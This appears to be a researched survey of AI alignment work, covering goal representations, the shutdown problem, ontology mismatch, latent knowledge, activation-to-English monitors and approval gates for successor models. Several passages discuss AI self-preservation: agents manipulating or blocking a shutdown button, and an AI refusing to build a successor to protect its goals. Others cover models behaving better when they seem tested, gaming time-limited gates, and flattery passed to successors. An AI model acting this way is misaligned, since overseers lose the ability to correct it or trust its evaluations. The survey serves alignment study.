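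Rajcic and Søgaard don't expect examining the network to solve this, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. For example, a mouse looking for something yellow may actually be looking for cheese.

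Some of their other examples are less of a problem. A stone surrounded by cheese gets a MEG of zero because it can't affect whether it gets any, and they accept that the measure may already handle this case. Everitt and colleagues also have an answer to the complaint about ability. In the experiment with 1,000 networks, one method failed on raw weights, which is weak evidence against reading a language model's activity while it runs.

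Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, have since provided stronger evidence that at least some goals have identifiable representations. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They looked for an internal state that appears before the model starts the task, lasts while the model carries it out, and works in different settings.

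They found one in the output of 122 attention heads, parts of the network that bring in information from earlier in the text. From this output, they could get a plain English description of the next task. Three tokens before the code for the task began, the description was right at least 90% of the time. When they moved the same output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually began the same task in C++, with success rates of up to 96% depending on where they took the output from. The output therefore carried something like "check for palindromes", independently of the code that does it.

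However, the model doesn't seem to maintain this goal from one word to the next. Its design doesn't let it carry a single internal state forward for long. Sen Sharma and colleagues think it repeatedly rereads the task list and compares it with the code so far to work out what remains. When they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to a different task about 94% of the time. Their evidence about how it tracks progress is weaker, because the matching experiment worked only 57% of the time. Whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal must be a single lasting state, which philosophers dispute.

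I would not expect this to persuade a determined sceptic, because the researchers chose the tasks and decided how to describe them.

But a measurement can depend on a choice and still be useful. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, and police can still use it to enforce speed limits. Someone worried that a model is protecting itself can name that goal in advance and check whether it predicts the model's behaviour in new situations better than rival explanations do. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools like this, as long as people state their assumptions. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, although they admit that people may soon use AI in ways the simulations didn't cover.

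### The shutdown problem

The theory of corrigibility began with agents whose goals were known. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues considered an agent that maximises expected utility and has a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that would make the agent shut down when the button is pressed, without trying to cause or prevent a press. The agent should also build other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

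The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose the agent expects 100 units of utility from continuing its work. A reward of only 10 units for shutting down gives it a reason to keep people away from the button, while a reward of 1,000 gives it a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method called utility indifference, which adds a correction to the reward for shutting down. If U_N is the agent's normal utility and U_S its utility for shutting down, the correction for an action a is

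f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

This makes the two cases equally good in expectation, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. But it also won't give up anything to keep the button working. For example, if it writes software for a fleet of diggers, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the diggers stop when someone presses the button.

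The correction also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

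These results need no unusual assumptions about agents. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents them as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. But a language model that doesn't make the effort to measure a block twice is not obviously maximising anything, so the theorems may not apply to it.

Later researchers have tried giving the agent different preferences. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*|

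## Whether models and people divide the world into the same concepts

A system can pursue exactly the goal people gave it and still do the wrong thing if it means something different by "safe" or "finished". Theorists worried about this well before today's language models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an ontological crisis, in which an agent learns a better model of the world and then can't tell what its goal refers to.

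### What happens to the diamonds

Soares and Fallenstein's diamond example poses a serious problem if the agent changes its model of physics after receiving its goal. Suppose designers build a diamond-making machine that models the world as a list of atoms, and write its goal as a formula that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours in the right arrangement.

When the machine switches to a quantum model, whose basic objects are fields, its formula for counting diamonds no longer applies to anything. If the machine then scores every plan at zero diamonds, it has no basis for choosing between them. A physicist who learns quantum theory can still recognize a diamond, and de Blanc suggests studying how people do this.

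An obvious repair is to find the patterns in the fields that behave as carbon atoms did in the old model. This works for ordinary diamonds, but the new model will also describe things that the old one couldn't. For example, the old model may have treated all carbon atoms as identical, while the new one distinguishes ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which slowly turns into nitrogen. The designers never decided whether a stone made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. A jeweller could ignore that question, but a machine built to make as many diamonds as possible will look for the easiest thing to make that counts as one, which may be something its designers never considered.

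Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want diamonds, not a high reading on a diamond counter, and the agent might tamper with the counter.

### Translating the goal

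De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Let U give the value of each state in the old model, and let φ turn each state of the new model into the state of the old model that it most resembles. The agent can then value a new state s at

U(φ(s))

If s resembles several old states, φ gives each a probability and the agent takes the average value.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction, and tests whether each model can reproduce the other's predictions. He translates a state in the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the answer back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A computer program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

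De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched them like this:

| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
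| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But suppose its designers had told it to stand on square 2 because they thought the charger was there. By the same table, new square 2 is worth 1 and new square 3 is worth about a half, so the agent goes to square 2 even if the charger is really on square 3. Neither model contained the designers' reason for choosing square 2, so comparing the models could not have revealed the mistake.

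De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and becomes impractical to compute for large models.

### Reading concepts and carrying goals across

The term "ontology mismatch" now covers two problems. In the reading problem, people have to work out a model's concepts to understand what it has learned and predict what it will do. In the carry-over problem, which is de Blanc's, an agent has to keep its goal intact when it revises its own concepts.

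People working on the reading problem can study a fixed model for as long as they like and discard a bad translation. In the carry-over problem, the agent itself translates, possibly with nobody checking, and then acts on the translation.

Language models may be less exposed to the carry-over problem than the diamond machine, because nobody writes their goals as formulas about atoms. A person who asks for a diamond uses the English word, which the model learned from people talking about rings and drill bits. A change in the model's understanding of physics needn't change how it uses the word, though it would still need some way to classify a diamond made of carbon-14.

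In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out a more precise version of the reading problem, called "eliciting latent knowledge". Knowledge is latent if a model has it internally but can't or won't state it when asked. Their main example also involves a diamond, this time in a vault. An AI runs the vault's defences and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the cameras. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, so its owners would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

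The owners could train the AI to answer by using cases where they already know whether the diamond is there. But an AI could get all of those cases right either by reporting what it has worked out about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the cameras would think. The two methods give different answers only when the cameras fool people, and then the owners have no correct answers to train on. Ontology mismatch makes this worse, because an AI that tracks the diamond in unfamiliar terms has to translate before it can report honestly, and predicting what a person would think may be easier.

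### How much do the concepts agree?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives several reasons to expect models and people to share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have divided the world into things that a word might name. Neural networks seem to contain representations of many human concepts. Engineers can also merge networks successfully, which would be surprising if each network represented things in its own way.

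They also cite a 2024 paper in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggest that modern networks are converging on common representations. Huh's team gave pictures to networks trained on images and the matching captions to networks trained on text, then checked whether the two kinds of network agreed about which items were most alike. Better language models agreed more with the image models. However, the agreement reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh's team left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. Even if two networks agreed perfectly about which items are alike, they could still stop calling something "safe" at different points.

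Earlier language models differed noticeably from one another in their categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) let categories emerge from models' representations and compared them with categories that people had labelled. Of the models ELMo and BERT, ELMo had a distinct category for people and BERT had one for dates, while both distinguished small numbers from large ones. The method can miss structure, so it gives better evidence that a model has a human category than that it lacks one.

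Chess allows a harder test, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero. They kept those that another version of the program could learn from examples and that didn't already appear in human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on new positions. Four players are too few to say how well this works in general, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts, though chess, unlike most of life, has outcomes everyone agrees on.

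Sometimes a model's concept seems alien only because people have misidentified it. One neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into a single neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire reinterpreted it as a detector of pointy objects. The neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

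Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, his estimate is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% measure different things, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautions that knowing what each neuron means doesn't guarantee a full understanding of the model, because a neuron for pointy objects might be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

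### Putting a model's activity into English

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders try to describe a model's activity in ordinary sentences. Nobody has a list of a model's true thoughts to train such a tool on, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without one. They start with two copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives h, a list of numbers representing the model's activity at one point in a text, and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average value of

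‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

A description does well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activity. After initial training on summaries, the tool accounts for 30–40% of the variation in activity, and the main training raises this to 60–80%.

In principle the two copies could achieve this with a private code. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from using one, but the researchers still needed to check that its words had their ordinary meanings. In one test they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, apparently the planned rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activity and added the difference to the model's activity. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings for the next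 line.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the method can reveal latent knowledge. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English, using 32 wordings of each question. Qwen saw either the text itself or only descriptions of its own activity at four to eight random points in the text. It did better from the descriptions with almost every wording, so its activity evidently contained information that it didn't use when it answered from the text.

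This is an example of latent knowledge, but an easy one, because people already have words for all three facts and Qwen had no incentive to hide them. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, which left less room for the descriptions to help.

Finding out why a model made a mistake was harder. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen thirty multiple-choice questions with a square marking the right answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge then used a description of Qwen's activity to decide whether the square had misled it. The judge's results stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and improvements to the tool didn't help. The activity may contain little information about what the model would have done in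 other circumstances, which is often what people investigating an accident want to know.

The descriptions also contain invented details. If a text mentions a dynasty, the tool may name a king who isn't in the text. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of false claims doesn't fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but gained more unsupported details. Chen's own training method limits these details while keeping the descriptions useful.

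Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones for the last 50 rounds of training. When they did this throughout, the descriptions became vague. Such a judge can also only check claims about the text, not a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore relied on indirect evidence. Their tool reported such suspicions more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

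Describing everything in English might reduce a concept with no English name to a clumsy paraphrase or leave it out. The 20–40% of the variation that the descriptions miss could be unimportant, or it could contain the concepts that people don't share.

People can recognize a concept inside a model without knowing what the model believes. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* reports that Chalmers distinguishes detecting the concept "war" inside a system from finding out whether the system believes there is a war or is trying to start one. Describing what is inside the model in whole sentences helps, but someone still has to decide whether a sentence about war describes a belief, a goal or something the model has just read.

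Anthropic already uses these methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey says his team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Complete understanding has proved difficult, while translating network activity into text looks tractable. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

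Lindsey sees reason to hurry because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People can therefore learn less from what it writes. The reading problem already exists, and it is getting harder in this respect even as the tools improve.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

The experiments on neural networks all bear on the reading problem. The networks' concepts stayed the same throughout each test, so the researchers did not check what happens to a network's goal when its concepts change. De Blanc did check this for the simple agent in his corridor. The network results are therefore only indirect evidence about the carry-over problem. If different networks tend to find the same concepts, an agent's next model will probably contain most of the old ones too.

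Wentworth and Lorell imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two things they can observe, X₁ and X₂, but who may explain them with completely different hidden variables, or "latents". They ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature, and Alice's latent is that temperature. It satisfies two conditions:

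- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows the temperature, one part of the gas gives her no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** She can work out the temperature from either part alone.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Bob's latent has to satisfy mediation too, so it must account for everything the two parts have in common. That includes the temperature, since each part reveals it, so Bob's latent must determine the temperature even if Bob has never thought of measuring it.

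No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Alice can then be sure of a translation only if X₁ alone determines her latent. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and every bias is equally likely. The side that comes up more often will differ between the two batches only about 2% of the time. Which side comes up more often is therefore almost redundant, and the coin's bias almost determines it.

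A diamond's structure seems a reasonable candidate for a natural latent. If someone cuts the stone in half, either half shows how the carbon is arranged, and once that is known, the tiny vibrations in one half are little help in predicting those in the other. If the structure is a natural latent, the machine with the quantum model should still have the old concept somewhere in that model. "Flourishing humans" is a less promising candidate, because half of somebody's life may not show whether the other half went well.

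The theorem shows that a translation exists but not how to find it, which could be very difficult in a large network. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions about X₁ and X₂ and on how to separate the two. Some data have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

### Sorting knowledge into notebooks

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation has a similar aim, but it covers whole systems of concepts. *Condensation*, Demski's review of Eisenstat's work, explains the theory using an imaginary information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list. Each notebook behind the desk is labeled with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook labeled with a question the visitor asked. The goal is to organize the notebooks so that clerks fetch as few pages as possible.

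Suppose fluid mechanics takes 100 pages to explain and population dynamics takes 80, and both also need the same 50 pages on differential equations. With these invented numbers, three arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluid mechanics | For population dynamics | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one volume | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 150 | 130 | 280 |
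| Three notebooks, one of them for the equations | 150 | 130 | 230 |

The three notebooks are at least as good as the alternatives whatever the visitor asks. Ordinary data compression only minimises total length, so the single volume would be good enough. Condensation also rewards storing shared knowledge separately, so "differential equations" becomes its own concept. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents and the number of pages is an amount of information.

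Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient arrangements contain approximately matching latents. Two people who organise the same knowledge well should therefore be able to translate between their concepts. Unlike natural latents, condensation also covers concepts that matter for only one question, such as the result of a particular coin flip.

The proof applies when information can be sorted very well, and real knowledge may be messier. It also assumes a fixed list of questions and ignores computational effort. A neural network has limited computing power, and its training rewards accurate predictions rather than well-sorted information. The neurons Cammarata studied suggest that networks may sort information fairly well anyway, but nobody has shown that they meet the theorem's conditions.

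Demski hopes that condensation will soon help theorists define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a way that allows concepts to change. The usual toy definition of corrigibility describes what happens when someone presses a shutdown button. An agent that replaced its model of the world could lose track of "button" or "someone", just as the diamond machine lost track of atoms. If every well-organised account of the world contained the concept of "being corrected by a person", the agent would find it again in its new model.

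Nobody has produced such a definition yet. To write one, theorists would have to choose which questions the concepts must help answer, and an agent interested in different questions might have no concept of being corrected.

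## Whether AI-assisted development already raises the problem of trusting a successor

No AI system yet designs and trains its own successor without people. But AI systems now write most of the code at some of the companies that build them, so each new model is partly the work of earlier ones. The problem of trusting a successor may therefore already exist in a weaker form. Whether it does depends on how much AI contributes and on who decides that the new model is good enough.

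### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Before Claude Code, its coding agent, launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line, and ordinary programs generate some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude.

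The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

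Anthropic also gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

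The size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The comparisons between models, and with the researcher, are more informative than the number itself. People also choose the goal and write the checks, so the test shows that Claude is very good at reaching a target somebody else has set, but it provides little evidence about whether Claude would set a good one.

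Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. It also says that AI agents and developers working together finished one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier.

Faster coding doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and the rest goes on training runs and deciding what to try. If AI cut the coding time to nothing, the whole project would go only

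1/0.7 ≈ 1.4

times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it too, because people there can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made the broader claim to the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk points out that he didn't say how large the effect was, and that his remarks don't mean Gemini can develop its next version on its own.

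For the successor problem, a model's influence on the next one matters more than speed, and the share of code written by AI doesn't capture all of that influence. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) lists several kinds of self-improvement already in use, in which models write training examples, invent tasks for themselves and grade answers. Developers of the most capable models now routinely use both synthetic data and AI graders. Engineers can't check millions of graded answers as carefully as they can check a piece of code before running it. If an older model slightly prefers flattering answers, it may teach the newer one to flatter.

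Weston and Foerster still class full recursive self-improvement as "theoretical". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own method of improvement. Most of the self-improvement loops they review stop making progress after a few rounds unless the system gets feedback from outside the loop on whether it is right.

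This could change within a few years. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark's newsletter reproduces a statement that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it is good evidence of what these companies expect, though they could be wrong.

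### Who approves the successor

A new system can get approval from people, from an automatic test or from the AI system it will replace.

| Who or what approves the new system | Example | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| People, with help from AI | Anthropic's and Google's main models | Yes |
| An automatic gate | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, in research |
| The agent itself, judging by its own goals | Schmidhuber's Gödel machine | Only on paper |

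People still decide whether to trust a successor, but much of their evidence now comes from AI. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which people had missed. But skilled engineers wrote that code, and Claude may find it harder to spot faults in code written by another copy of Claude, since both could have the same blind spots. The reviewer also doesn't check whether a change would alter the next model's goals.

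Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another Claude.

People could lose control over which changes get approved without deciding to give it up. If reviewers receive eight times as much code and work the same hours, a change that used to get an hour of attention gets seven and a half minutes. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. An engineer in that position can check whether the errors have stopped, but probably can't study every fix as closely as someone who had spent four years writing them.

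Kavukcuoglu says Google will keep human oversight because it doesn't want to lose control of more capable systems. Weston and Foerster want developers to build AI that does research with people at every step, which they think would be faster and safer. Both plans depend on people having enough time and understanding to reject something flawed that looks fine.

With an automatic gate, a program makes the decision. In the original Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, an agent could rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would be beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine works without proofs. Zhang and colleagues describe it as able to rewrite the code that organises its own work, but reliant on outside benchmarks and human-designed criteria to judge whether a new version is better. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, because nothing in the process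 has to prove that its own reasoning is sound, but the only evidence that the new version is better is that it did well on the tests.

A related system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves its evaluators along with its agents. This could keep the tests from becoming too easy, but it also makes a rising score harder to interpret, because the standard may have changed.

No deployed AI system decides, based on its own goals, whether to let a successor replace it, so the successor problem in its original, reflective form has no known real example yet. But people already have to decide whether to trust new models that older models helped build, partly on evidence from those older models. Researchers can already study how that trust goes wrong.

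### Could small faults grow?

Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It presents this as a possibility and offers no measurements of it. The opposite could also happen if well-behaved models find better alignment methods than people have, or are wise enough to stop when they can't find any.

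Some invented numbers show how much depends on the direction of change. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000. If each generation is half as bad again as the last, the tenth successor will misbehave in

0.1% × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 5.8%

of tasks. If each generation is only half as bad as the last, the rate will fall to about one in a million.

After a single generation, though, developers couldn't reliably tell the two futures apart, because in 2,000 test tasks they would expect only three failures in the bad case and one in the good case. Anthropic has a similar fear, that people won't be able to build and check the tools they would need to know which way things are going. More testing would help with failures that testers can recognise, but less with a model that behaves better when a task looks like a test.

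### What an automatic gate can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of a program that approves other programs. It treats the current AI system as a program p and a proposed replacement as a program q. The approving program is a gate V, which must always reach a decision. V(p, q) is 1 if the gate accepts q and 0 if it rejects it. J is a program's true quality, and there may be no general way to compute it.

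An ideal gate would meet two conditions:

- **Soundness.** It accepts q only if J(q) > J(p).
- **Completeness.** It accepts q whenever J(q) > J(p).

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can meet both for every possible program. In their simplest case, a program has quality 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and quality 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0, so any program that outputs 1 would be an improvement. Now somebody proposes a program q that runs the gate on itself and does this:

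- if V(p, q) = 1, output 0;
- if V(p, q) = 0, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way, so q exists.

A gate can fail even if it only has to pick one improvement from a list. The list could contain endless copies of the current program and one special program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. If the gate picks the special program, it gets no improvement. If it picks a copy or nothing, it misses the only improvement on the list. The gate fails even if it can read the code that generates the list.

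The theorem also rules out a gate that flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. If such a gate existed, someone could build a perfect one by simulating every possible run of flips and taking the more likely answer. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a system that sees enough acceptances and rejections can learn to predict the gate's next decision.

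A gate can easily be made sound by rejecting every successor, or complete by accepting every one. A gate that requires a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, is sound if its proof system is, but it fails to accept infinitely many real improvements. A developer who mainly fears bad successors might accept that limitation, although a competitor with a less strict gate could then move faster.

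### A rising score and a worse program

It helps that developers limit how long their tests run. Suppose the gate tests a limited number of candidates for at most T steps each, and accepts one only if it scores higher than the current program within that time. q can compute the gate's decision only by running the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores zero. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate like this is sound and will find an improvement if there is one among the candidates, as long as "improvement" means a higher score on the time-limited test.

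Their next result shows how little that can be worth. Take a test with ten tasks and a time limit. The original program gets all ten right but takes too long, so it scores zero. Each new version does one more task quickly and gets one more task wrong:

| Version | Right, within the limit | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Test score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
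| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, but the final program can do only half of what the first could. None of the programs is designed to fool the gate, and none refers to itself.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would show that version 0 was the best. They don't know how quickly quality could fall if the system proposing the updates learned when to expect the longer tests. A lab can also keep its old versions and compare the newest model with all of them, not just the previous one. This would help here only with the longer time limit, because version 5 beats every other version on the short test.

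The Löbian obstacle is a different problem because it arises only for agents that act on proofs, and it arises even when the successor is honest. The gate theorems apply to any automatic procedure that always reaches a decision, including one that uses only benchmarks, and the difficulty comes from candidates that can respond to the decision. The two problems also differ when computing power is limited, because Critch's version of Löb's theorem still applies, whereas a time limit on testing defeats q.

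A worst-case result may have little bearing on ordinary cases. The theorem guarantees that every automatic gate gets at least one program wrong, but that program might never turn up. Similarly, no software can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, yet people still find most of the infinite loops in their code. Moser and colleagues do not claim that any particular AI system is broken, and they say that useful gates are possible in restricted settings.

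The "good if rejected" half of q also seems artificial, since developers have little reason to fear a model that would have behaved well if they had rejected it. The other half is more realistic, because a model could behave well while it thinks it is being tested and differently once in use, without running a copy of the gate. The ten-task example may matter most in practice, because it only requires the test to be shorter than the work people care about. A model could get better at hour-long tasks and worse at month-long ones, and a lab that tests only hour-long tasks would keep approving it.

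The theorems don't cover a gate that relies on a person's judgment, because a person isn't a program of the kind they describe. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. This is a sensible precaution, but the theorems don't guarantee that the person will do better.

### An experiment on drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift as a model repeatedly improved its work. They gave the small open model Qwen3-8B 189 tasks, divided equally between programming, school mathematics and questions that people often get wrong because of common false beliefs. The model had up to 20 improvement cycles per task. After each cycle, an index compared the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical patterns of its output with those of its earlier output. The process stopped if the index rose above 0.44,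 a limit the researchers had set from a few trial tasks.

| Type of task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Drift rose in the first few cycles and then mostly levelled off. The average trend was mildly upward, but 121 of the 189 tasks showed no upward trend. The model broke the researchers' rules only on the truthfulness questions, where 91 of the 170 violations involved making something up and 48 involved overconfidence. It may have broken no rules on code and mathematics partly because those rules were easier to check automatically.

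The results suggest that a model can gain a lot in skill while gaining little in honesty. They are much weaker evidence about successors, because improving the answer to one task is very different from building a new model. The index also measures changes in output, not goals, so a corrected answer counts as a change, but a new goal might barely register if the model writes almost the same thing as before. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the last cycle, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The exact numbers are too uncertain to rely on until someone repeats the experiment.

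### Would an AI want a successor?

The discussion so far assumes that AI systems will agree to build their replacements. Salib, who first made his argument in 2023, thinks an AI free to choose would often refuse, because it wouldn't know how to make the replacement share its goals.

He imagines an AI that developers reward for making paper clips. During training it always made them by bending metal, so it has come to care about bending metal. It considers building a more capable successor and training it with the same reward. The successor might discover that casting clips in a mould is quicker, and come to care about casting. It would then do better by the standard of the reward, but it would also be a powerful rival for the metal that the first AI wants to bend.

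So copying the reward doesn't copy the goal. The first AI can't easily copy the goal directly either, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers in a network that neither people nor the AI can fully interpret. Even an exact copy of the first AI could be a competitor, if each wants to be the one that bends the metal.

Researchers have seen the first step of this scenario in a simple system. They trained an AI in a world where keys were scarce and rewarded it only for opening chests with them. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It had apparently learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself.

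An AI's response to this danger depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning its successors. If it can improve itself before it recognises the danger, it will start, then stop when it sees the risk. If it learns to align its successors before it can improve itself, it has no reason to stop. Salib thinks AI will most likely recognise the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align successors last, in which case it will wait before improving itself. He predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

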